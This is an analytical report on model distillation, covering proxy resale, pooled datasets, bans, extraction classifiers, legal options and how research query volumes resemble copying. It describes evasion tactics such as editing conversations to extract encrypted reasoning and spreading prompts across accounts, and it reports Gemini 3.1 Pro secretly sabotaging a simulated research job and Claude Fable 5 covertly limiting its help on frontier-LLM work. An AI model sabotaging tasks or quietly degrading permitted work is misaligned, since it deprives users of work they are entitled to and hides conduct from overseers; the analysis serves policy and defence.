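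It is unclear how far this trade has developed. The most specific claim is Anthropic's accusation that SenseTime bought conversations for training. Anthropic says SenseTime also used Claude to write the software that processed the data, which may explain how Anthropic knew. But Anthropic names no vendor and has published no records, so the claim rests only on its own account.

Anthropic's case against MiniMax is weaker. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up its proxy service to collect conversations, because the shell company behind it had no obvious links to MiniMax and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The secrecy is suspicious, but any reseller might specialize in models that its customers can't buy directly. The evidence Anthropic describes doesn't show that MiniMax kept the conversations or trained on them.

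Qian reports that Chinese developers say proxies harvest logs in at least some cases, and that some developers call log sales the real source of profit. She writes that systematic harvesting and sale remain unverified, but later says that proxy users' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets", which goes further than her evidence. She found several public datasets of reasoning attributed to Claude Opus 4.6 with no clear source, but their owners could have collected the reasoning from somewhere other than proxy logs.

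UA.News repeats a claim by an unnamed source at a cloud company that Chinese intermediaries charge as little as 10% of the real price because they store queries and answers to train their own models. The low price is only weak support for this claim, since shared subscriptions, stolen cards and substituted models can also make access cheap. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also says that developers buy logs, but it offers no separate evidence, so it shouldn't count as confirmation.

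Operators can therefore keep conversations, and some probably do. The claim that they sell them to AI developers rests mainly on Anthropic's statements, and there is no public estimate of how much is sold.

### Pooling answers openly

People with legitimate access can pool the answers they collect without buying any accounts. Ten colleagues who may each collect 1,000 exchanges have 10,000 between them, and a new student adds another 1,000. If the allowance resets with each project, the original ten can collect 30,000 over three projects. They may not intend to evade the limit, since researchers routinely share data. There seems to be no documented case of a research group pooling answers to get round a cap, but few per-researcher caps have existed.

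Publication is much better documented. Stanford released Alpaca's 52,000 examples, so anyone can train on them without querying OpenAI. Other groups have published conversations that ordinary users had with commercial models:

| Dataset | Approximate size | Models | How people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, as used for Vicuna | 70,000 conversations | ChatGPT | Users posted their own chats |
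| WildChat | 1 million conversations | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Users got free access and agreed to publication |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | 25 models, both open and closed | Users tried chatbots on a public website |

The million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from about 210,000 internet addresses, or roughly five per address. A cap strict enough to prevent that collection would have made the service useless. Like the proxies that allegedly sell logs, WildChat's researchers paid for access, passed it on to the public and kept the conversations, but they told users what they were doing and asked for permission.

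These collections show that pooling can gather a million conversations, but they don't show that training on them would copy a leading model. Gudibande and colleagues trained models on ShareGPT and found that they learned ChatGPT's style without gaining much ability. Many of LMSYS-Chat-1M's answers came from open models, and the closed models in all three sets are now old. A new collection of long agent sessions might be much more useful to a copier. Researchers could build one by asking volunteers to donate their logs, without any volunteer exceeding their own limit.

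### When the provider knows everyone

A per-person limit works better in a small group that the provider has vetted. An extra identity on an open API may cost $20, while one in a vetted group may require a post at a recognized institution, a reference and an approved project. A copier can't buy 1,200 of those in bulk, so lowering the limit reduces how much they can collect.

The operator knows who belongs to which laboratory and which projects share data, so it can also set one limit for a group of colleagues and carry their total over from one project to the next. Commercial providers already apply limits to organizations, but as the dating-app case shows, an organization on an open API may be just another disposable account. A university laboratory is much harder to fake. The right size for the shared limit depends on the research it has to allow.

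Anthropic reports that it saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public, while seven Chinese companies allegedly targeted its public models. This fits the argument but doesn't test it well, because copiers could easily use other strong models instead, and Anthropic could have missed an attempt.

The advantage also depends on checking who is using the access. The shop that Cheng described rents out accounts that both the customer and the registered person can use, so a real person has passed the identity check but someone else may be typing. A research programme that vets applicants once and then gives them an ordinary account has the same weakness. Access to an enclave is harder to lend out, because researchers work inside the operator's own system. An approved researcher could still pass answers to someone outside, but would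 be risking their career, and is unlikely to do that for the $2 that an Indonesian villager is paid for the use of their face in an identity check.

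## Do account bans, identity checks and terms of service reduce distillation?

Providers of open APIs mostly admit anyone who accepts their terms and then remove those they catch breaking them, whereas an enclave checks people before admitting them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its defences, which combine bans with technical barriers, had cut the amount of data copiers collect from Claude by 90 to 99%. Two weeks later a press report claimed that two of the accused companies had trained new models on OpenAI's answers instead. Bans can protect one provider without doing much to reduce copying overall.

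### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's Services Agreement generally forbids customers from using its models' outputs to build competing AI models, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from training competing models or reselling access without approval. In 2025, Google's terms for the Gemini API also prohibited using it to develop competing models.

None of these clauses clearly defines "competing". The three companies sell models that write, translate, program and answer questions, so almost any language model could count as a rival. A hospital that trains a small model on GPT's answers to sort its letters probably isn't competing, but a company that sells a programming assistant trained on Claude's answers probably is. The s1 student is harder to classify. Its makers gave it away for research, but anyone can use it in place of a paid reasoning model.

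The terms also have exceptions. OpenAI's business terms have long let customers fine-tune models that OpenAI hosts, and train models that classify data if they keep those models in-house. OpenAI also offers business customers tools for distillation, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The same training procedure can therefore be permitted in one case and forbidden in another.

Rules about location are easier to apply, because the provider doesn't have to find out what a customer did with the answers. Anthropic offers no commercial access in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any organization more than half owned by companies based in a region it doesn't serve. But excluding a country sends its honest users to reseller proxies, where their requests make those of copiers harder to detect.

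Anthropic tightened its Usage Policy again with effect from 12 November 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT describes two additions in *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude*:

- Customers may not profit from personal accounts, resell subscriptions through third-party proxies, or misrepresent their product or its users when they build Claude into a service.
- Nobody may get paid features with stolen credentials, false payment details or other ways of avoiding payment.

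Anthropic's policy covers subscribers, API customers, customers of cloud platforms, authorized resellers and the people who use their products. The company can respond to a breach with a warning, a limit on the speed or volume of access, a suspension or a permanent ban.

These changes give Anthropic clearer grounds for closing a reseller's accounts, but a reseller who already uses stolen cards is unlikely to stop because of a new clause. On 23 November, eleven days after the changes took effect, Feldman, Dagher and Xiao still described open sales of access to Claude in China. They probably did much of their research before the changes, so this is only weak evidence that the new terms failed. The effect of any term depends on whether the provider can find the people who break it.

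### Telling a campaign from a busy customer

A single request rarely reveals that someone is distilling a model. Anthropic's example is a prompt that any business might send, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The company became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

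Suppose 500 accounts each send 200 such prompts a day. None of them comes near a rate limit, and a provider that checks accounts separately sees 500 moderate users. If it groups accounts by payment method, network address, timing and wording, it sees 100,000 near-identical requests a day from what looks like one operator. Request volume is useful evidence here only after the provider has linked the accounts.

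Repetition alone proves little, because an insurer that summarizes claims may send the same instructions a million times with a different claim attached. But the insurer's requests come from one organization, and the answers are useful for handling claims. Someone distilling a model tends to concentrate requests on an ability that a developer would want to train, such as programming with tools, and to ask for the reasoning behind each answer, though some honest research looks much the same. According to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*, Anthropic advises other companies to watch for continuous attempts to draw out chains of thought and to build classifiers that recognize these traffic patterns.

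Copiers can weaken each signal by rewording their prompts, spreading them over more subjects or mixing them with other people's requests. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, using several types of account made it harder to see that they belonged to one operation. A copier who has to send irrelevant prompts to look normal pays for answers he doesn't want, but if he buys access through a busy proxy, other customers supply the irrelevant prompts for free.

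The timing of a ban also matters, because a ban can't recover answers that a copier has already stored. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic seems to have recognized much of the Alibaba traffic only later, if the fivefold difference between its two counts reflects late detection.

### Bans, identity checks and shared warnings

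In the best-known ban, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API in the summer of 2025. *Wired* reported that OpenAI had been connecting Claude to its internal tools and comparing it with its own models. Anthropic told the magazine that OpenAI's technical staff had broken the terms by using Anthropic's coding tools, while OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Such decisions depend heavily on how the provider interprets its own terms, because the same comparison can serve as a safety test and as preparation for a competing product. The ban was easy to enforce because OpenAI was using accounts in its own name.

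Banning an account doesn't stop an operator who hides their identity from opening another. Anthropic began photo checks in April 2026 but didn't apply them to everyone. The checks may have stopped other people, but they didn't prevent Alibaba's alleged campaigns, the largest on record, which came later. Account sellers now offer verified identities too.

After a ban, a copier could also continue saved conversations from a new account. Claude returns its reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. On four recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic now lets only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, reuse it. If any other account sends it, the API drops the reasoning and processes the request without it. Claude Opus 5.5 is not among the four, although Moonshot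 and others allegedly targeted Opus models.

This measure makes bans more useful, because a banned copier loses unfinished material along with the account. It does not protect reasoning that the copier has already turned into plain text.

Providers also warn each other. When OpenAI shut down the July campaign, it passed its findings to other developers, according to iXBT's *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026). Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities and industry partners where it considers this appropriate. If one company links a network address, payment card or distinctive prompt to a campaign, another could use that information to block the campaign at the start. There is no public count of campaigns stopped this way. Operators can replace cards and addresses as they replace accounts, so warnings about them lose value quickly,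 but a description of the method may stay useful for longer.

### What fell by 90 to 99%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites "early evidence" that the amount of data harvested by distillers has fallen by around 90 to 99%. The summary at the top of the page says that the rate of distillation has fallen by more than 90%. A passage quoted in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* says that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

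A tenfold fall is 90% and a hundredfold fall is 99%, so these figures look like a single measurement. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* also treats them as one, and applies the percentages only to reasoning data. If that is right, Anthropic has not claimed that copiers collect 90% fewer answers. A copier who now gets ordinary answers or summaries instead of full reasoning would count towards the fall, even though he is still training a student model on Claude's output. Experiments with reconstructed reasoning suggest that he would lose part of the benefit, perhaps half on some tests, and would lose less after reinforcement learning.

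Copiers keep a tenth of what they had after a 90% fall and a hundredth after a 99% fall, a tenfold difference. The table applies both falls to Alibaba's busiest reported day of about 3 million exchanges, assuming every exchange had yielded usable reasoning. The agent column uses the earlier illustration of 50 exchanges per task.

| Exchanges a day | 1,000 mathematics solutions | 10,000 agent tasks | 1.2 million answers |
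|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 29 seconds | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| 300,000, after a 90% fall | 5 minutes | 40 hours | 4 days |
| 30,000, after a 99% fall | 48 minutes | 17 days | 40 days |

A 90% fall in the rate of collection would delay the largest operators only briefly. A 99% fall would delay broad copying by more than a month, which matters when companies release new models every few weeks, but these operators could still copy a narrow skill within an hour. Smaller operators would face longer delays. After a 99% fall, someone who had been collecting 10,000 exchanges a day would need over 30 years to collect the 1.2 million answers.

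Anthropic can count reasoning tokens because it keeps both prompts and answers. To count the tokens that distillers extracted, it also has to decide which accounts belong to distillers and which passages of an answer reveal hidden reasoning. The detectors that block extraction presumably help it decide. If distillers found a method that the detectors miss, Anthropic's count would fall even if the true number didn't. Clubic notes that the results rest on internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protection will last against new techniques. To check the results, an outsider would need the logs, a sample of missed cases and the dates of the two periods being compared.

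Press reports differ slightly on how quickly Anthropic banned accounts. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic often closed them within two hours of a campaign's start, while Clubic reports that it sometimes did. The two-hour figure can cover only campaigns that Anthropic detected.

An account can also collect a lot of data in the two hours before a ban. At the lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5, it can collect 48 million output tokens, or about 10,000 worked solutions of the length used for s1. About 210 such accounts running together could collect 10 billion tokens, the size of OpenThoughts 3, in the same time, though it would take more accounts if new ones start on lower limits. Even at ten requests a minute, a single account would get 1,200 answers in two hours. Quick bans can therefore protect against broad copying when limits on new accounts are low, but they hardly protect against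 narrow copying.

### How much of the fall comes from bans?

According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning between accounts and conversations, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract that reasoning, and acts against persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. The article gives no separate figure for any of these three measures.

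The restrictions on reasoning address a method by which a copier could take a conversation containing encrypted reasoning, change the messages or instructions before it, and get Claude to print the reasoning in plain text. The API now returns an error if the reasoning comes back with different instructions, tools or messages from those that produced it. This blocks the method on every account to which the rule applies, no matter how many the copier owns, whereas a ban closes one account at a time.

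The classifier covers requests that get past such rules. In a two-stage design, a check that uses little compute typically screens all traffic and passes doubtful requests to a slower, more careful one. Anthropic says the classifier is comparable in strength to its defences against bioweapons and mistakenly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate use. The press reports don't give the share of extraction attempts it misses, which would be a better measure of how well it prevents copying.

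Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, even when Claude wrote no answer. This makes it more expensive to test thousands of extraction prompts, as one of the accused companies did, unless the tester is using a stolen card. Honest customers now pay for some requests that the classifier blocks by mistake.

IBTimes UK links the fall in reasoning tokens to the new classifiers, and The Straits Times links it to restrictions on access to reasoning. Neither credits mainly bans. This seems right, because Anthropic was already banning accounts before February, and the volumes it reported kept growing until the summer. Bans may still have helped by making each attempt harder, particularly once copiers could no longer move saved reasoning to a new account.

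Anthropic could separate some of these effects with data it already has. On some models, the rule against editing conversations applies only to newer API accounts. If extraction fell sharply among new accounts and barely changed among older ones, the rule probably caused much of the fall. The comparison would be imperfect because copiers could switch to older accounts to avoid the rule. The measures also arrived within about six weeks of each other, leaving little time to observe any of them alone.

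These measures have been expensive for Anthropic, which gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic, according to Clubic. At $20 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in $20 million, although much of the traffic was probably cheaper input. The lost revenue makes it more believable that Anthropic blocked a great deal of use, but some of that use may not have been distillation, since proxies also carry other customers' requests.

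### Less copying, or copying from someone else?

A press report on 28 October said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained new models on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*, these were DeepSeek's version of V4.1-Flash, launched on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released the week before the report. Sources told reporters that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the companies towards OpenAI, whose API defences they considered looser.

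If a provider cuts copying of its own model by a share *r*, and copiers replace a share *d* of what they lost with equally useful answers from elsewhere, the total falls by

$$R = r\,(1-d)$$

Suppose distillers take all their outputs from one provider, which then cuts their access by 95%. If they replace none of the loss from other providers, total copying falls by 95%. If they replace four fifths of it, copying falls by 19%. If they replace all of it, the provider has protected itself but total copying is unchanged. Nobody has published an estimate of *d*, the share of the loss that distillers replace.

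The dates fit two explanations equally well. One is that Anthropic's defences pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot to Astra. Anthropic's stricter rules for new accounts date from 31 August, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about six weeks before DeepSeek's launch. The other is that Astra attracted them because it was new and very strong. Copiers had followed new models before, as MiniMax allegedly did during its campaign, so DeepSeek and Moonshot might have gone to Astra even if Claude had stayed as easy to copy.

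OpenAI traced part of the July campaign against it to people linked to Moonshot, so they were already using its models before the autumn. The American agencies list models from four providers among those that Chinese companies distilled. A copier with accounts at several companies can shift requests between them in an afternoon, and for some jobs he loses little quality by switching. Interconnects observes that cleaning and refining existing data can be done with many different APIs, though one tends to be best.

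OpenAI may have been slower to respond than Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the activity began on 1 July, so OpenAI took four weeks from the first request to stop it, or a few days from the peak, compared with Anthropic's two hours. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because it dated the beginning afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Anthropic's figure covers an unknown selection of campaigns.

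The October report is also the only public evidence for the move, and it is unverified. If it is true, providers' warnings to each other did not prevent the copying of Astra, even though OpenAI had publicly linked Moonshot to distillation a few weeks earlier. Knowing which company is behind a campaign doesn't help providers much in recognizing its next set of accounts.

Providers' incentives make a common defence difficult. A provider that blocks copiers pays for the classifiers, annoys some customers and loses sales, while one with looser defences collects the copiers' fees. If blocking makes a competing developer fall behind, the provider's other rivals benefit too. Anthropic argues that protection requires cooperation among model developers and the cloud platforms that sell access to their models. The displacement formula supports this, because *d* falls only when the alternatives also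 get harder to copy.

Even then, published model weights would leave a gap besides the weakest provider. If a developer publishes the weights of a model trained on Claude's or Astra's answers, others can distil that model on their own computers without an account. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Astra on one programming test, though nobody has confirmed this independently. A good enough open copy would make later bans at every provider less useful, at least for protecting the abilities the copy already had.

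### What a court could do

So far the accusations concern broken service agreements, and no court has found that the alleged conduct occurred. The terms forbid what the companies allegedly did, but they can be hard to enforce because they bind only whoever accepted them. That person may be a reseller, a shell company or an Indonesian villager who received a dollar, and the provider would have to connect them to the developer that trained the model. It would then have to prove what the answers were worth to that developer and collect the money, probably in China. The provider may have no contract to enforce against a company that bought the answers from a third party.

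Copyright is a weak alternative to terms of service. American copyright law requires a human author, so text that a model wrote by itself generally has no protection. If a person contributed enough for an output to be protected, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms leave the rights with the customer, not the provider. Both companies have defended their own training on copyrighted books as fair use, which would make it awkward for them to argue that training on their models' outputs infringes copyright.

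Trade-secret law may protect a model's hidden reasoning better than its visible answers. A trade secret must have economic value because others don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. A company that encrypts its model's reasoning has at least taken steps, whereas an answer sent to millions of customers is hard to call secret. American law allows people to reverse-engineer a secret but not to acquire it by misrepresentation, so using false identities could count heavily against a copier.

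The number of queries could also matter in court. In *Compulife v. Newman*, the defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million free life-insurance quotes generated from Compulife's database. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking so many could amount to theft of a trade secret even though each quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a finding against the defendants. An AI provider could argue by analogy that a million answers reveal something that one doesn't. The analogy is imperfect because Compulife's quotes came from a fixed database, while a model writes new text each time.

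Governments can act without waiting for a provider to sue. Feldman, Dagher and Xiao call the resale of Claude and ChatGPT in China illegal and argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue the sellers. Pursuing them would raise prices for everyone who buys accounts from them, including people who aren't distilling models.

Other measures reduce the reward for copying by restricting where the finished model can be sold. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had barred civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products because of its operations in China, not specifically because of distillation. Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the White House began considering a ban on businesses using Chinese models after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Under such a ban, a copier would lose its American customers but could still sell elsewhere. Dagher's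 main concern is that American firms build training data and sell it to Chinese laboratories, which API defences can't prevent. He argues that existing law could stop those sales. Until it does, a developer that loses access to Claude can still openly buy some of the material it needs.

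## Can honest research be told from distillation by its volume?

Researchers who test closed models also send them large numbers of prompts, many nearly identical. The biggest alleged distillation campaigns are larger than any study described here, but one medical bias study collected more answers from each model than DeepSeek allegedly took from Claude before February 2026. The content of the answers is a better guide than their number, but it can't distinguish some research from distillation, because a mathematics benchmark produces the same kind of worked solutions that a copier wants.

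### How a study reaches a million outputs

Omar and colleagues wanted to know whether language models give patients different care according to who they are. As *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the study, they took 1,000 emergency cases, wrote each in 32 versions that changed the patient's social background but not the medical facts, and put them to nine models. They collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The size of such a study is a product:

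$$\text{outputs} = \text{prompts} \times \text{conditions} \times \text{samples} \times \text{models}$$

Each of the nine models gave about 189,000 outputs. The cases had 32,000 versions in total (1,000 × 32), so each model must have produced about six outputs per version. These could be repeated samples or answers to separate questions.

Each factor is necessary. Without the 32 versions there would be nothing to compare, and with only a few cases, one unusual case could produce the result. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. The bias appeared in all nine models, which a study of one model could not have shown.

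For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 410,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice, and collected answers from 12 closed models. If every model answered every request, that makes about 4.9 million answers, including about 2 million each from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had five models each in the study. Claude 4 Opus also wrote a scoring scale for each request, which would add at least 410,000 exchanges to Anthropic's count.

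Automated audits use fewer but longer conversations. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), one model (the auditor) invents a situation and plays the user, the target model responds over many turns, and a third model judges the transcript. Anthropic ran 111 scenarios with each of five auditors, which gave 555 transcripts for each of 14 targets. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), which used Petri, limited the auditor to 30 turns. At that length, 555 transcripts would take up to 16,650 exchanges with each target. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, so the same design would now take up to about 27,000.

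In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents built on nine models, seven of them closed, through 21,730 attempts at tasks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The attempts used 2.5 billion tokens, or some 115,000 each, and cost about $40,000 in total. If each step added 2,000 tokens and the agent resent its whole history every time, an attempt had about ten steps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's data had grown to 29,923 attempts across 54 models by October 2026.

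The last row of the table comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), in which Jones, Tong and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 hazardous substances. The first row is an illustration that assumes solutions as long as those in s1. Figures marked "est." are based on the assumptions above or, for the bias and value studies, on guesses of 100 and 500 tokens per answer.

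| Study | Kind | Outputs or exchanges per model | Tokens per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 with 16 attempts per question | Benchmark | 8,000 | 38 million (est.) |
| Anthropic, Petri | Automated audit | Up to 16,650 (est.) | Over 10 million (est.) |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Agent evaluation | 24,000, in 2,400 attempts (est.) | 280 million |
| Omar and colleagues | Bias | 189,000 | 19 million (est.) |
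| Zhang, Sleight and colleagues | Conflicts between values | 410,000 | 200 million (est.) |
| Jones and colleagues | Red-teaming | Up to 1.9 million (est.) | Little new text, since most tests scored a fixed answer |

The two largest studies had authors at Anthropic, who may not have faced the same limits or bills as outsiders. Published volumes therefore show what researchers managed to collect, which for outsiders may be less than they wanted. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* notes that agent data lacks many combinations of model and benchmark because the tests are so expensive.

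### Why rare behaviour takes so many tries

Some of these numbers come from a limit that no clever design removes entirely. If a model does something with probability *p* on each try, the chance that *n* independent tries all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% sure of seeing the behaviour at least once, a researcher has to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

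To be confident of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tries, a researcher needs about 30,000 tries. One sighting gives little information about how common the behaviour is. To measure its rate to within a fifth either way, the researcher needs to see it about 96 times, which takes about 960,000 tries.

| True rate | Tries to see it at least once | Tries to measure the rate to within a fifth |
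|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 96 million |

Comparing models also takes many tries. A researcher needs about 235,000 tries on each model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that misbehaves once in 10,000 tries and one that misbehaves twice in 10,000.

Small samples are enough to detect common behaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put 12 models through a simulated research job 20 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs, so the behaviour clearly recurs in that setting. Ten other models never did, but a model that sabotaged the work 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to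 rank models by rate.

Rates far below 14% matter because people use these models so much. Jones and colleagues note that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, something that happens once in 10,000 queries happens 100,000 times a day.

They also found a way to test less. Some prompts are much likelier than others to produce the bad behaviour, and most of the risk comes from the worst few. The method extrapolates from the worst prompts in a small test to the worst in a large deployment:

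1. For each test prompt, measure the probability *p* that it produces the behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, where 1/*n* is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

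One study used 900 prompts to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but the method still gives a developer advance warning of the risk.

The reduction in queries depends on using log-probabilities for the first step, as Jones and colleagues mostly did. Log-probabilities give the chance of a particular answer without generating it repeatedly. With most closed models, a researcher would instead have to sample each prompt many times. Taking 3,000 samples of each of the 900 prompts would require 2.7 million exchanges, 30 times as many as sending all 90,000 prompts once. Hiding log-probabilities to slow down copiers therefore also makes honest researchers send more queries, so they are harder to tell from copiers by volume.

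### Where the volumes overlap

A thousand worked solutions were enough to copy a narrow skill. Every study in the table collected more than a thousand outputs from each model, and a search for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 tries would do the same. A limit on volume alone therefore cannot allow this research and also prevent the copying of narrow skills.

Distilling broad reasoning took about a million answers. The bias study collected 189,000 outputs per model, about a fifth of that, and the value study collected about two million from each of two providers. The smaller alleged distillation campaigns are also comparable in volume to research. The volumes reported by Google for its own case and by Anthropic for the first DeepSeek case are both lower than the bias study's total for a single model.

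The alleged MiniMax and Alibaba campaigns are much larger than anything in the table. The gap is wider when measured in tokens. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, compared with 2.5 billion for the whole agent leaderboard. For scale, Olmo 3, an open model, used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens.

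A provider that has linked one operator's accounts could therefore treat hundreds of millions of exchanges as very unlikely to be research.

### What a student could learn from research data

Omar and colleagues' 1.7 million outputs concern 1,000 medical cases, so a student model's training data would repeat the same chest pain or broken wrist again and again, followed by similar recommendations. A search for a rare behaviour can be narrower still, sending one prompt 30,000 times. Red-teaming mostly collects refusals, which might teach a student model when to refuse but not how to program.

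The OpenThoughts experiments, which used sixteen answers per question, showed that repetition alone doesn't make data useless. Those answers were long solutions to hard problems, however, and nobody seems to have tested thousands of short answers to one prompt. The last thousand would probably add little.

The value study is harder to classify. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues deliberately varied their requests, and at least 150,000 of them differ in topic or in the opinion the user expresses. A student model trained on Claude's answers might pick up its manner and its preferences between values. That could be useful to someone building a chatbot, but it wouldn't supply the reasoning or agent skills that most of the accused companies allegedly wanted.

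Running a benchmark produces exactly the data a copier would collect. Sixteen attempts at each question in MATH-500 give 8,000 worked solutions, which the researcher marks right or wrong, just as a copier would. Agent evaluations produce similar data. Kapoor and colleagues also published all their logs so that others could study how agents behave, and someone building a rival model could download them too. The logs contain about 2,400 attempts per model, including failures, which is far fewer than the 10,000 completed tasks in the earlier illustration.

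Audits and distillation can both use a closed model to grade outputs. Petri's judges, which include two Claude models, score each transcript on 36 default dimensions. In Anthropic's pilot, each judge scored 7,770 transcripts. A provider would struggle to tell from the requests alone whether the scores were for a paper or a training run.

Anthropic's signs of distillation are massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts and content that is valuable for training. The bias study has the first two but not the third, while a large enough mathematics benchmark has all three. Requiring all three would therefore clear the bias study but still flag some benchmarks. Those benchmarks differ from distillation in how the answers are used afterwards, which the provider can't see.

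### Credits, and people who pose as researchers

Research access programmes usually limit how much credit a researcher gets rather than the number of exchanges. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in API credit, and Anthropic has given free credit to outside AI safety researchers. Researchers who need more can generally pay for it, within the ordinary rate limits.

At an assumed $20 per million output tokens, a $1,000 credit buys about 10,000 solutions of the length used for s1, ten times as many as the s1 student needed. Evaluating agents uses up the credit much faster. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent across a selection of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800, and the cost of a single benchmark at up to $2,829 for the best models. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work in business software,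 one run of 555 tasks cost an estimated $16 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $191 with Claude Opus 5, so the credit would pay for five runs with Opus.

So a grant too small for much agent research is more than enough for someone copying a narrow skill. Free credit also attracts people who aren't researchers. Anthropic lists educational accounts and security research programmes among the most exploited routes to fraudulent accounts, though it doesn't say how many accounts came through each.

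This accusation is against people who posed as researchers, so it is not evidence that researchers copy models. But Anthropic's stricter checks on these routes also affect genuine applicants, especially those whose credentials are hard to verify, such as independent researchers and students at little-known universities.

### A student in Hong Kong, and Fable's hidden limits

In November 2026 a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology complained on X that Claude had restricted his research. *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения*, an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives his account. He was using a strong open model to generate training examples, and Claude to submit the jobs and analyse the results. He said Anthropic's safety system treated this as training a competitor, moved him from Claude Opus 5.5 to the older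 Opus 5, ended his sessions and blocked work on two kinds of fine-tuning.

The article documents only one case, although its headline claims that Anthropic is blocking paying users en masse. Anthropic had not commented when the article appeared, and there seems to have been no public reply or independent confirmation since. If the student's description is right, he wasn't distilling Claude, because his training examples came from another model. He could still have broken Anthropic's term against training competing models.

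The student's location may also matter. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Hong Kong, and in October it began suspending accounts there that connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that people in Hong Kong mostly register through Singapore addresses and use foreign payment details. Such accounts look much like fraudulent ones. But the student described a weaker model and interrupted sessions, which fits a filter on his work better than a regional ban.

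An earlier case makes his story more believable. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June, said the model would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and limit its effectiveness without telling the user. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the affected work included debugging AI code as well as training rival models. Engadget also says the documentation didn't disclose the restriction, but Willison's account, that Anthropic disclosed it inconspicuously in the system card, seems more accurate. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible.

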